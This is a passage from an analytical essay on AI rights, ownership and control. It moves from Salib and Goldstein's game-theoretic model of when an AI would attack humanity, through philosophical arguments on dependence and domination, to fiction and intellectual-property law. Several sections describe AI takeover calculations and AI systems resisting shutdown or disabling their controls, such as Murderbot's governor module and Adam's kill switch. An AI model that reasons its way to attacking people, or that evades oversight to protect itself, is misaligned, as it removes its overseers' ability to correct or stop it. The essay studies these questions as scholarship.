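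Past trade therefore can't keep the peace by itself, and each side must expect enough trade in the future. For the same reason, peace requires that the two sides not know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would both attack in that round, and would then have no reason to hold back in the round before it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed end.

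Even if both sides are patient enough, they may still attack each other, since a side that expects an attack does better by fighting. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade as long as it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth only 5,100, it should attack once it puts that chance above about 9%. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, partly because giving something up would make a human attack seem less likely.

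They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who could go on being useful to each other, so we can learn little from them about how one party would behave once it no longer needed the other.

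### When one side can win outright

An AI that defeated humanity would no longer have to deal with humans repeatedly, so it would lose its reason for restraint. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had no use for human labour, but they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful. Even an AI that was better than humans at every job might pay them to maintain its server farms, because its own time could be too valuable to spend on that work. Economists call this comparative advantage. It doesn't guarantee people a living, though. If the AI were short of energy that humans need to survive, the energy used to keep them alive could be worth more to it than their work.

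War also destroys things the winner would want. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War would be worth 40% of the original resources to each side, so both would prefer a settlement that gave them more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, war would be worth 76% to the AI and 4% to humans. A settlement would still be possible, but it would have to leave the AI with at least 76% of everything, so an AI with the power to win might keep the peace on terms that people would hate.

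The 5,000 payoff may also be too low for a strong AI, because a winner can keep producing after the war. Suppose it could earn an amount *w* in every round without any human help, in addition to the 5,000. Peace would then require

(3 − *w*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5,000.

If *w* is 2, *d* must be at least 0.9998. If *w* is 3 or more, no amount of patience is enough to prevent an attack. Above 3, patience makes an attack more attractive, because the winner would earn more alone than from trade. Whether rights keep people safe therefore depends heavily on whether the AI still gains from having people around.

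Salib and Goldstein suggest some ways to delay that point. The law could give an AI rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous, and punish violations severely. Governments could build an imperfect off-switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. These measures might help while AI and humans are roughly similar in strength. They would work less well against an AI that could hide its purchases or disable the switch first.

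### Hoel and Aguirre's case against AI rights

Salib and Goldstein think that granting AI systems rights is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argue the opposite in *The Rights Monster* (2026). They consider separately whether AI systems deserve the rights of natural persons and whether giving them the rights of companies would be useful.

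Hoel and Aguirre argue that a natural person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes experiences that feel good or bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their design, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind because it would not belong to one lasting self. The problem is worse for advanced systems, which increasingly work as swarms. If hundreds of copies of a model share one job, it is hard to say which of them would be the person, or whether that person still exists after the job ends.

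This is a good reason to doubt that current systems are persons, but it is less relevant to cruelty. A being could suffer for a few minutes without having a lasting self, and most people would think it wrong to cause that suffering for no reason. A rule against needless cruelty can therefore still apply even if the argument is right.

They oppose company-style rights for AI because of the power those rights would give it. In a companion essay, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel writes that the purpose of rights is freedom from control, so giving them to AI means losing control of it. Because AI systems can multiply in a way that people can't, their copies would soon outnumber human voters if they could vote. Hoel expects that some AI systems would use almost any right to press for more, and that people would listen, because a chatbot can plead its own case and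 seems much more human than a company. He also warns that companies run by AI would inherit the many rights companies already have, including the right to spend money on elections.

The voting example is alarming, but the rights Salib and Goldstein propose do not include the vote. Companies are a mixed precedent for the slide Hoel predicts, because they have gained many person-like rights over several centuries but generally still cannot vote for a president or a parliament. Hoel and Aguirre have a stronger argument about property, which Salib and Goldstein do want AI systems to have. A rich AI could pay for lobbyists and advertising, and might use them to remove the limits that Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on.

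Rights do not always rule out control, however. The law already allows officials to quarantine people or detain them before trial. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that US law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for an AI with the full rights of a natural person. Permanent deletion might be unlawful, but officials could suspend a dangerous system, store its weights and current state, and review the decision regularly. An AI that expected to be switched on again would also have less reason to resist being switched off than one that expected deletion, though this difference would largely disappear if the suspension had no likely end.

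Hoel and Aguirre would keep natural persons in control of AI systems, register the systems, and require that a court can read the reasons for the systems' decisions. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning neural networks designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Building such networks would be a practical way to follow Bryson's rule, but it would not remove the danger that Salib and Goldstein describe, because a system with no experiences can still have goals and resist being switched off.

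## Philosophical arguments that masters come to depend on their servants

An AI system that never resists its owner could still leave the owner worse off if the owner becomes unable to manage without it. The best-known discussion of this kind of dependence is a few pages by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel about a lord and his bondsman. More recent writers have made related arguments about automation, superintelligent AI and the modern state.

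### Hegel's lord and bondsman

The passage comes from Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), also translated as *Phenomenology of Spirit*. Hegel claims that a self-conscious being exists as such "only by being acknowledged". Someone may feel sure that they are free and independent, but they need another self-conscious being to confirm it.

When two such beings meet, each risks its life in a fight to the death to prove that it is independent and not tied to mere survival. But a death would defeat the purpose, because a dead opponent cannot acknowledge the survivor. The fight leads to a lasting relationship only if one of them submits to stay alive, becoming the bondsman of the other, who becomes the lord.

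The lord now puts the bondsman between himself and the world. If the lord wants dinner, the bondsman digs the hard ground and the lord only eats. The lord has all the enjoyment and none of the struggle with things that resist. But his victory is incomplete, because he fought for acknowledgement from an independent person, and the only acknowledgement he gets is from someone he has made dependent.

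The bondsman gains more from the arrangement than he seems to. The fear of death has shaken his attachment to everything he took for granted, and service teaches him to hold back his own desires. His work also produces things that last, unlike the dinner the lord eats. When he builds a table, he can see his own thought in its shape. He discovers that he has a "mind of his own" through work that seemed to express only someone else's will. Hegel thinks both the fear and the work are necessary, and that without the fear this independence would be mere stubbornness. The bondsman therefore comes closer to true independence than the lord does, although he is still a bondsman when the passage ends.

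Most of these steps require a servant with a mind, because only a self-conscious being can fight for acknowledgement, give it, fear death or recognise itself in its work. A machine without experiences cannot acknowledge its owner, however warm its messages, but this does little harm while the owner's friends and colleagues still do.

The lord withdraws from the world whether or not the servant has a mind. A lord fed by a robot knows as little about soil as one fed by a serf. The argument about the servant's growing skill also applies in part to AI. Further training can make the kitchenware shop's agent better at ordering stock, without giving it self-understanding, while the shopkeeper gets worse at the task.

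### Coeckelbergh and the distant master

In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applies Hegel's passage to automation. He thinks the main problem is that humans will remain masters, although people have long warned that robots will enslave them. Automation makes humans vulnerable because they rely on the technology, and alienated because it stands between them and nature. Both effects can occur even if the machine has no inner life.

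To the objection that somebody still has to keep the machines running, Coeckelbergh replies that monitoring a machine is not work as he defines it, which is mixing one's labour with nature. He does count repair, because it involves know-how and brings people back into contact with things. On this view, a shopkeeper who reads the ordering agent's report each morning is still a distant master, but would be less distant if they sometimes did the ordering by hand.

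The distance also depends on how much people delegate. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot remains closer to the patient than one who leaves the whole operation to a machine. Some technology reduces distance. A remotely operated robot, for example, lets people explore a planet they could not reach themselves.

The argument may apply too broadly. Most people who eat bread have never harvested wheat, and few of them mind. People are also glad to avoid some kinds of work, such as removing sewage by hand. But people who cannot bake can still rely on bakers, whereas full automation could leave a society in which nobody knows how. The argument is therefore most convincing for skills that people would need if the machines stopped. Novelists have often imagined that situation, and experiments on lost skill can partly test it.

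Coeckelbergh himself doubts that "master" and "slave" are good words for people's relations with technology. He thinks they are more useful for drawing attention to relations between people, including who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

### Sparrow and the kind master

A person can be in someone else's power without having lost any skills. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, they might keep humans as pets "if we're lucky". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this outcome would be a disaster. He assumes for the sake of argument that there is a real risk that human research will lead to a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field.

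Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. A tax that voters can repeal is not arbitrary. The steel-factory owner, who may close her plant at will, dominates her workers even if she never closes it. A superintelligence that could do as it liked with people would also dominate them, even if it were kind.

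Democracies deal with this problem by putting checks on governments, so people might try to do the same with an AI. The AI could ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks consultation is not enough, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must explain itself, and citizens must be able to stop it if the explanation does not convince them, if necessary by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could defeat any such attempt, so it would listen to people only for as long as it wanted to.

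Builders might instead try to make the AI incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow accepts that freedom would survive if the AI could not act against human interests, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. The limit would also be dangerous because it would hold the AI to one idea of human interests even as people's own idea changed. An AI that permanently enforced the values of 2026 could leave people in 2076 with no way to object.

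Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why familiar checks might fail together. A central bank's reasoning can be hard to follow, but legislators can compensate by questioning its officials, comparing inflation with the target and changing the bank's mandate. If an AI is far more capable than its overseers, every check weakens at once, because each relies on their ability to judge the AI's performance. Even if they have the legal power to override the AI, they cannot use it in practice.

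But people can sometimes stop what they do not understand. A patient can refuse an operation without knowing any surgery, and an engineer can cut the power to a data centre without following the model's reasoning. This power to stop an AI could restore people's freedom if the AI could not block it and people could use it without serious harm to themselves. Dependence threatens the second condition even when the AI is not especially clever. If switching off the model also stopped hospitals, payments and food deliveries, officials would hesitate to do it, and whoever controlled the model would know they were reluctant.

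Rost leaves open whether several AIs with different goals could check one another. This might prevent any one of them from ruling alone. But unless people could remove any of the AIs without another AI's help, they would still depend on the AIs remaining rivals.

The companies and governments that run current systems hold most of this kind of power. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten republican liberty. Checks are more promising here, because courts and regulators can overrule a company.

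Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but questions whether that would always be bad. God, if God exists, could also interfere in anyone's choices, so Sparrow's reasoning implies that people should want God not to exist. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that has or nearly has its own superintelligence. An AI that could overrule people would stop them, which seems better than having an AI that could not. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

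This example shows that freedom is not the only thing that matters, but in it the AI's reasons are right by assumption. People living under a real superintelligence might have no independent way to check whether its reasons were right. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who rightly have power over their children. That power ends when the children grow up, whereas a superintelligence might never give up its power. Luck acknowledges important differences between the two cases and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

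### When institutions no longer need people's labour

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a different relationship, in which ordinary people resemble the bondsman and institutions resemble the lord. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour. AI could remove that need for labour and thereby weaken people's influence as voters and consumers.

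In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants educated workers and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

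If AI did most of this work, a state could collect its taxes from AI companies and use machines to keep order. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without any AI seeking power. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals, and a cautious state would fall behind its competitors.

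They compare such states with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. This is some of their best evidence, but it is not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can apparently survive a change in how they are funded. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people.

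Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people can keep their wealth without working. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, governents can tax those wages. Davidson agrees that most people could lose influence, but expects power to pass to a small group of humans. He sees no convincing reason why the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, provided their AI systems told them the truth. He also thinks that a gradual problem would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably pursued human interests.

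Kulveit replies in *Also very rough response*, an online discussion of Davidson's objections, that property and taxation both rely on the state to enforce them. Davidson answers that property already relies entirely on the state. A further reply is that a worker who loses their savings can still live on wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, and it applies to anyone who would live on dividends or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using the state to share out AI wealth would give the state more power over the people who receive it.

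Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power would keep real power, noting that the British state still does many things in the king's name. Another participant objects that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and Parliament's later requests were persuasive partly because kings remembered this. The example looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account for including only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice changes, argue about them and organise against them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major conflict. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance also depends on what people can withhold. A dockers' strike works because ships need unloading, and it would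 achieve little in a port that machines could run alone. If so, people have more power to resist before AI replaces them than afterwards.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What it predicts | What people could observe if it were true |
|---|---|---|
| Hegel | A master gets little satisfaction from the approval of a dependent servant | Owners who believe that an AI has a mind still value its praise less than an independent person's |
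| Coeckelbergh | People who only supervise machines become distant from the work and vulnerable | In an outage, they cope worse than people who have kept doing or repairing part of the work |
| Sparrow | People live at a superintelligence's mercy, even if it treats them well | They cannot overrule it or switch it off, and they change their behaviour to please it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions serve people less as they need less human labour | Public services and political rights weaken as AI replaces workers and taxpayers |

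Evidence that AI systems treat people well does not count against Sparrow, because a kind master is still a master. A better test is whether people can challenge and overturn an AI system's decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar standard and argues that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. A city cannot do without its waterworks, but residents keep some power over the water supply if they can replace the people who run it. To test whether it could replace an AI system, a government could rehearse switching to another and record what failed.

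Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, AI's share as a separate category, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would show how much work people had handed over, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement with Davidson, who also expects people to hand over nearly all of it. The two views differ on whether people at the top, such as shareholders and ministers, would lose control too. Davidson would be right if workers lost influence but shareholders and ministers could still change what their AI systems did by giving new instructions.

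## What fiction about owned and hired machines shows

Fiction writers have been inventing terms of ownership for thinking machines for more than a century. Their stories can work as thought experiments. The writer decides who owns a machine, under what contract, and how people control it, then shows what people do under those rules and what they forget how to do.

### Robots sold as cheap labour

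The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), a play Karel Čapek wrote in Czech in 1920. In it, a company on a remote island makes artificial workers from a substance that behaves like living matter, and sells them as goods. Its general manager, Harry Domin, dictates a letter refusing to pay for robots spoiled in transit. When a visitor, Helena Glory, says her town council "engaged" some robots as street-sweepers, Domin tells her the council bought them.

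In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a robot costs $150 with its clothes, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workers and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food, so factories that do without robots will go out of business. The managers think robots want nothing, so they make little effort to control them. If a robot throws down its tools and gnashes its teeth, they send it to a stamping mill. The head of research, Dr Gall, gives robots pain nerves so that they will stop damaging themselves. Later, at Helena's request, he secretly makes a few hundred of them more like people, and one of these, Radius, leads the attack on the factory. Radius tells Helena that humans "only give orders", which makes them much like the lord in Hegel.

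People are in trouble well before the robots attack. Ten years into the story, they have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them. Gall says nobody dares to propose stopping, because it is more convenient to let robots do the work. Busman, the business manager, says demand controls the factory's output, not the management. This is much like the competitive trap that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

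The robots depend on people too, because they cannot make more robots without a secret formula. The besieged managers decide to trade it for safe passage. Busman suggests shelling the factory once they are out at sea, so the robots would get nothing, but Domin insists on an honest sale. Then they learn that Helena burned the formula that morning to put an end to the factory. The robots kill everyone except a builder, Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later eight million robots have worn out and nobody can replace them. Salib and Goldstein's peace depends on continuing trade. In Čapek's play each side badly needs something from the other, but the managers have only one thing to sell, and Busman sees that they will have no reason to keep the bargain once they have escaped.

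Čapek explains convincingly why nobody stops the factory, but his account of why people stop having children is unconvincing. Gall admits that scientists cannot explain it, and the play is not evidence that cheap labour makes people infertile. Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the machines. In a reply quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

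### An android's ownership in court

"The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, concerns Data, an android whom nobody bought and who serves as an officer in Starfleet, a space service. A scientist, Bruce Maddox, wants to take Data apart so that he can build more androids. Data doubts that Maddox can put him back together, and resigns. Maddox replies that Data cannot resign because he is property.

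According to the official synopsis on TrekCore, legal officer Phillipa Louvois first rules for Maddox based on a twenty-first-century precedent. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, challenges the ruling, which leads to a hearing. Because Louvois is short of staff, Picard must defend Data, and Picard's first officer, William Riker, must argue for Maddox. If Riker does not do his best, Louvois will rule for Maddox immediately. Data is therefore legally property unless someone successfully argues otherwise.

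Riker argues that Data is simply a machine that a man built. As DeCandido recounts in *Star Trek* (2011), Riker has Data demonstrate his strength, removes Data's forearm and finally switches him off in front of the court. Switching Data off is shocking, but it is a weak argument for ownership, because an anaesthetist can also make a patient unconscious without owning the patient.

Picard accepts that Data is a machine but denies that this makes him property. He says parents create children without owning them, a comparison Bryson rejects. He also takes up his friend Guinan's point, quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, that many worlds have had "disposable creatures" to do the dirty work. One android is a curiosity, but Maddox hopes to build many, and Starfleet would own them all. Picard then asks Maddox to define sentience, and Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness.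 Data is plainly intelligent and self-aware, but nobody in the courtroom can explain how to measure consciousness.

According to WikiTrek's *The Measure of a Man*, Louvois rules that Data is a machine, that he is not "the property of Starfleet", and that he may choose whether to undergo the procedure. The official synopsis describes this as a finding that nobody owns him, but her words are narrower. She does not decide whether Data is conscious or has a soul, and she says nothing about androids not yet built.

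That gap matters in a later episode, "The Offspring", in which Data builds a daughter, Lal. According to an episode guide, *Star Trek* (2012), Picard complains that Data did not consult him, and Data points out that nobody else on the ship consults the captain before having a child. Starfleet then takes an interest in Lal, and Picard has to argue about an android's rights again.

The ruling is still a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty. If Louvois wrongly frees Data, Maddox loses an experiment he could ask to run another day, but if she wrongly hands Data over, the mistake may be irreparable. This reasoning suits cases where studying a machine could destroy it. It helps less when the owner can copy the machine and study it without interrupting it.

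### Robots in the home

Carlsson's *Persons or Property?* examines the legal status of the robots in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), Jeanette Winterson's *Frankissstein* (2019) and Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021). The robots never get a hearing in any of the three novels. The law treats them as objects, whether they write poetry or have a vocabulary of 200 words.

McEwan's narrator, Charlie, pays £86,000 for a robot called Adam. He considers himself legally responsible for whatever Adam does, while the manufacturer keeps a right to inspect Adam. Adam has disabled his own kill switch, and the manufacturer's engineer comes to turn it back on. The buyer therefore carries the liability while the maker keeps much of the control. Carlsson argues that when Adam breaks Charlie's wrist, the law would treat Charlie as a man who has hurt himself with something he bought. Charlie's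 later attack on Adam with a hammer would likewise count only as destroying his own property.

Adam also goes to the police with evidence that Charlie's girlfriend lied in court. Charlie wanted a useful companion, but Adam obeys the law more strictly than Charlie does. Charlie hasn't decided whether loyalty or honesty matters more when the two conflict, a decision that anyone who wants both from a machine has to make.

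In Winterson's novel, the businessman Ron Lord prefers to rent out his sex robots. He copies the car-rental trade, so customers avoid the trouble of repairs, storage and updates. Ishiguro's Klara is a robot companion for a sick girl, Josie. A man who works with such robots politely asks Klara whether scientists may open her up to see how she thinks. Josie's mother, who owns Klara, refuses out of kindness, but Klara has no say in the decision.

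Carlsson uses the legal scholar Therése Fridström Montoya's distinction between a legal person, who has rights, and a legal actor, who is able to exercise them. A small child is a legal person but needs an adult to act for it. Adam can analyse a legal problem and deal with the authorities, so he has much of what a legal actor needs, but he has no rights of his own to claim. On this view, making a machine better at law brings it no closer to being a legal person. Carlsson also notes that a full legal actor needs moral competence, including free will, so skill with documents would not be enough to make a machine one.

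### Machines for hire and machines in debt

Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017) is about hiring a machine rather than buying one. Its narrator is a security unit, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that privately calls itself Murderbot. A company owns it and rents it to scientific expeditions. The clients have little choice, because the company will not insure an expedition that does not rent one. The units also record what clients say, and the company searches the recordings for anything it can sell.

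A device called a governor module is supposed to keep Murderbot obedient by punishing it. Murderbot has secretly disabled the module, and uses its freedom mainly to watch television serials while doing its job. Its clients are relying on its goodwill, but they still believe the module protects them because Murderbot behaves as it would if the module worked. So months without an accident are poor evidence that a control works.

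The module would not have protected them anyway, because a control that forces a machine to obey makes it obey whoever holds the control. An enemy uses override devices to make other security units kill the clients they are guarding. Murderbot can protect its own clients partly because the company does not control it, but that protection depends on what this particular unit wants. At the end, the expedition's leader buys out Murderbot's contract and offers it a home in a society where robots are citizens with human guardians. Murderbot slips away, apparently because it does not want even a kind guardian.

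The indentured robots in Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous* (2017) start life owing their makers the cost of their manufacture, and must work for up to ten years before they can become free. A debt is normally fair because the debtor agreed to it or received something, but these robots did not exist when somebody decided to spend the money. Indenture still sounds fairer than outright sale because it ends.

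Newitz adds that the owner to whom a robot owes labour can also program the robot's feelings. Paladin, a military robot, becomes attached to Eliasz, the human agent it works with. When it temporarily gains control of its own mind, it finds the programs its owners installed to make it loyal, and it has to work out how much of the attachment is its own. Petersen's happy launderer never faces this question, because the story ends before anyone shows it how its desires were set. In Newitz's world, the law on owning machines also harms people who own none, because companies use it to justify indenturing humans. The argument is that if beings equal to humans may owe years of labour, so may humans.

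### Pets that grow up

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn as children do. The company Blue Gamma sells them as pets. The customer owns the digient, Blue Gamma owns the software that runs its mind, and another company runs the virtual world. The main way to control a digient is to restore an earlier copy of it. When some digients pick up swear words, Blue Gamma restores them to a version that has not heard any.

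In Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", a company called Blue Gamma sells digients, software creatures that customers raise in a virtual world. Nobody rebels, but most customers get bored and suspend their digients, and Blue Gamma closes. A few owners, including Ana, a former zookeeper, keep raising theirs for years. When the virtual world goes out of fashion, other people leave, and the digients have almost nobody to talk to. Moving them to a newer platform means rewriting the software that runs them, which the owners cannot afford. The owners' attachment makes them dependent on the digients, and both depend on a platform that no longer has much of a business.

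The owners look for a buyer who wants the digients they have raised. One company wants a machine that responds like a person but has no claim to be treated as one. Another, which makes sexual companions, would pay for the move in return for copies of the digients that it can alter to love its customers. Marco, a digient owned by Derek, wants to accept this offer. He also hopes Derek will set up a corporation around him so that he can become a legal person, a scheme with real counterparts among companies run by AI.

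Incorporation would let Marco sign a contract but would not make him mature enough to understand it. Derek has to judge whether he is, as a parent would, and money depends on the answer. Copying makes that judgment harder. The Marco who agrees can go home while a copy works for the company, so he has less reason to read the contract carefully than a human worker who has to live with its terms. The copy will remember agreeing, but the company will then change what the copy wants.

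### Obedient machines that do harm

In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a vast Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Nobody owns it in any useful sense. A Central Committee makes announcements, and people send complaints to another committee in charge of repairs. They have no contract to cancel and no other supplier. The penalty for serious misbehaviour is expulsion to the surface, where they expect to die.

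Forster's characters have lost their skills and their physical strength, since their society kills infants who look likely to grow strong. When faults appear in the music, people complain, but the committee tells them to be patient and they get used to the noise. They get used to foul bathwater as well, and then the beds stop arriving. They have given up even the repair work that Coeckelbergh values, and the apparatus that mends the Machine now needs mending too. No living person understands the whole Machine, and when it stops, the people die.

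In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids, which never break down, arrive in an American town and offer their services for free. Their only rule is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They soon replace the police and bank tellers, and they ruin Underhill, a dealer in simpler machines. Because almost anything can hurt somebody, they supervise almost everything people do. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy.

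The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, wants to stop people from exploiting them, so he designs them so that no one can interfere with them. As a result, he cannot correct their rule when he sees that it is a mistake. Sparrow has the same worry about permanently fixing one idea of human interests in a superintelligence. Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids' central machinery on a distant planet and fails. After they operate on him, he says he is content, so high customer satisfaction in this town would not show that the humanoids serve people well.

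Forster's people could have helped themselves by practising old skills and learning to make repairs. Those remedies would not help Underhill, because the humanoids forbid him to do many things he can still do. He needs a way to overrule them.

### What a story can establish

A single story can show that a set of rules does not fit together. Williamson needs only a man who wants to do something risky to show that serving people, obeying them and guarding them from harm can conflict. The example works even though the rhodomagnetic beams his plot depends on do not exist. Wells shows in the same way that obedience and safety do not always go together. Fiction is also good at making clear what someone stands to lose. A contract for a digient would not describe an animal left in an empty world, but Chiang spends most of his novella on this.

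A story can't show how likely its events are. Writers need conflict, and a play about robots that swept the streets reliably for forty years probably wouldn't hold an audience. The number of unhappy endings in fiction is therefore not evidence that such arrangements end unhappily. An author can also simply decree a result, as Čapek does with the missing children. The reader has to check whether each step depends on how people and machines might behave or only on what the plot needs.

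### One robot, one body

Some legal scholars argue that fiction has affected the law in a less obvious way, by shaping how writing on robot law pictures a robot. They trace this picture to Čapek and to Isaac Asimov, whose stories of the 1940s and later made robots safe by giving them built-in laws. In it, a robot has its own body and is separate from the people who use it, and the main worry is what will happen to those people. Legal articles therefore tend to define robots as physical objects and to use cars and drones as examples, and they pay less attention to software that gives negligent financial advice.

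Fiction does have bodiless machines, such as the ship's computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the heroes of such films often win by finding and destroying a physical core. The critics show convincingly that fiction and legal writing picture machines in the same way, though it is harder to show that lawyers got this picture from novels and films. A personal injury lawyer has good reason to think first of cars, because cars injure people. Some legal scholars already treat tax-preparation software as a robot. American judges have long used "robot" for a person who merely follows instructions, which is nearly the opposite of Radius or Adam.

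These stories give a misleading picture of the AI agents that businesses rent over the internet. A town council that has bought Čapek's robots can keep using them after Helena burns the formula, because each lasts up to twenty years. The kitchenware shop's agent would stop working when the laboratory withdrew its model, as would every other agent running on that model. Charlie can destroy Adam with a hammer, whereas a shopkeeper who deletes the agent's account leaves the model weights untouched. Murderbot can leave by walking onto a ship, but a rented agent trying to leave would have to copy its weights onto other computers and keep them running.

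AI models also differ from Newitz's indentured robots in cost. Newitz assumes that each robot is expensive to make. Training a model is expensive, but starting another copy costs little beyond the use of some chips, so it is unclear what any one copy would owe. The makers could divide the training cost among millions of copies, and each might then clear its debt within hours, or they could charge the full cost to every copy and never free any of them.

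Williamson's and Chiang's stories are closer to how businesses use AI now. Williamson's humanoids have bodies, but a single distant centre runs them all, so the townspeople cannot change anything by dealing with the humanoid in their kitchen. The owners in Chiang's story keep complete copies of their digients and could restart them at any time, but the digients would wake up in the same deserted virtual world.

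## What the law says about who owns an AI system

In law, AI systems are things, and only legal persons can own them. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found no court or government that had recognised an AI as a legal person, with one doubtful exception. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never released any supporting documents, and Liebman thinks the announcement was probably a publicity stunt.

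US law has not settled whether an AI system is a product, a service, a platform or something else, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out. This makes ownership harder to protect, because much of property law developed around things like land and cattle. Copying a model's weights, unlike stealing a cow, leaves the owner with the original.

### Rights that protect a model

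A laboratory that keeps its weights private relies heavily on trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If an engineer leaves with a copy of the weights and sells it to a competitor that knows where it came from, the laboratory can sue them both. It has no trade secret claim against a competitor that trains a similar model independently. The protection also tends to end once the information becomes public. If the engineer posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, the laboratory can still sue the engineer, but a court is unlikely to keep treating the weights as secret.

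Copyright covers the code that programmers write to train and run a model. It is doubtful that it also covers the weights, at least in the United States, where a work needs a human author, because an automatic procedure sets them. A developer could argue that people selected the training data and designed the procedure, much as a photographer picks the scene and the lens. If copyright does cover openly published weights, the developer can enforce its licence against anyone who copies them; otherwise, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it.

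Contracts fill some of these gaps. A laboratory's terms often forbid customers to resell access or to train a rival model on its answers. But suppose a customer collects a million answers and passes them to another firm, which uses them to train a cheaper model. Nobody has copied the weights, and the second firm never accepted the terms. The laboratory can close the customer's account and sue for breach of contract, but stopping the second firm will be harder.

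In practice, a laboratory protects its weights best by keeping them on its own guarded machines and letting customers only send requests. Possessing the weights is separate from having legal rights over them. A thief who has a copy can run the model without any right to do so, and a laboratory that has published its weights cannot get the copies back, whatever rights it kept.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author or inventor

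Owning a model does not settle who owns what it produces. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by applying to register copyright in a picture and listing his own AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. As Liebman reports, a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that an AI system is not an "author" under the Copyright Act and so cannot hold copyright in its works. The court relied partly on provisions of the Act such as those that refer to an author's lifespan and heirs. It did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author of a picture made with AI.

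Thaler also named a system called DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion under British law in 2023. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's patent appeal in 2023 and his copyright appeal in March 2026, so both American rulings stand.

In the British case, Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. He relied on the principle of accession, under which a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf. The court rejected the argument because accession applies when one physical thing produces another, and an invention is not a physical thing. If no human contributed enough to count as the inventor, perhaps nobody can patent the result.

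### Whether a state could make an AI a legal person

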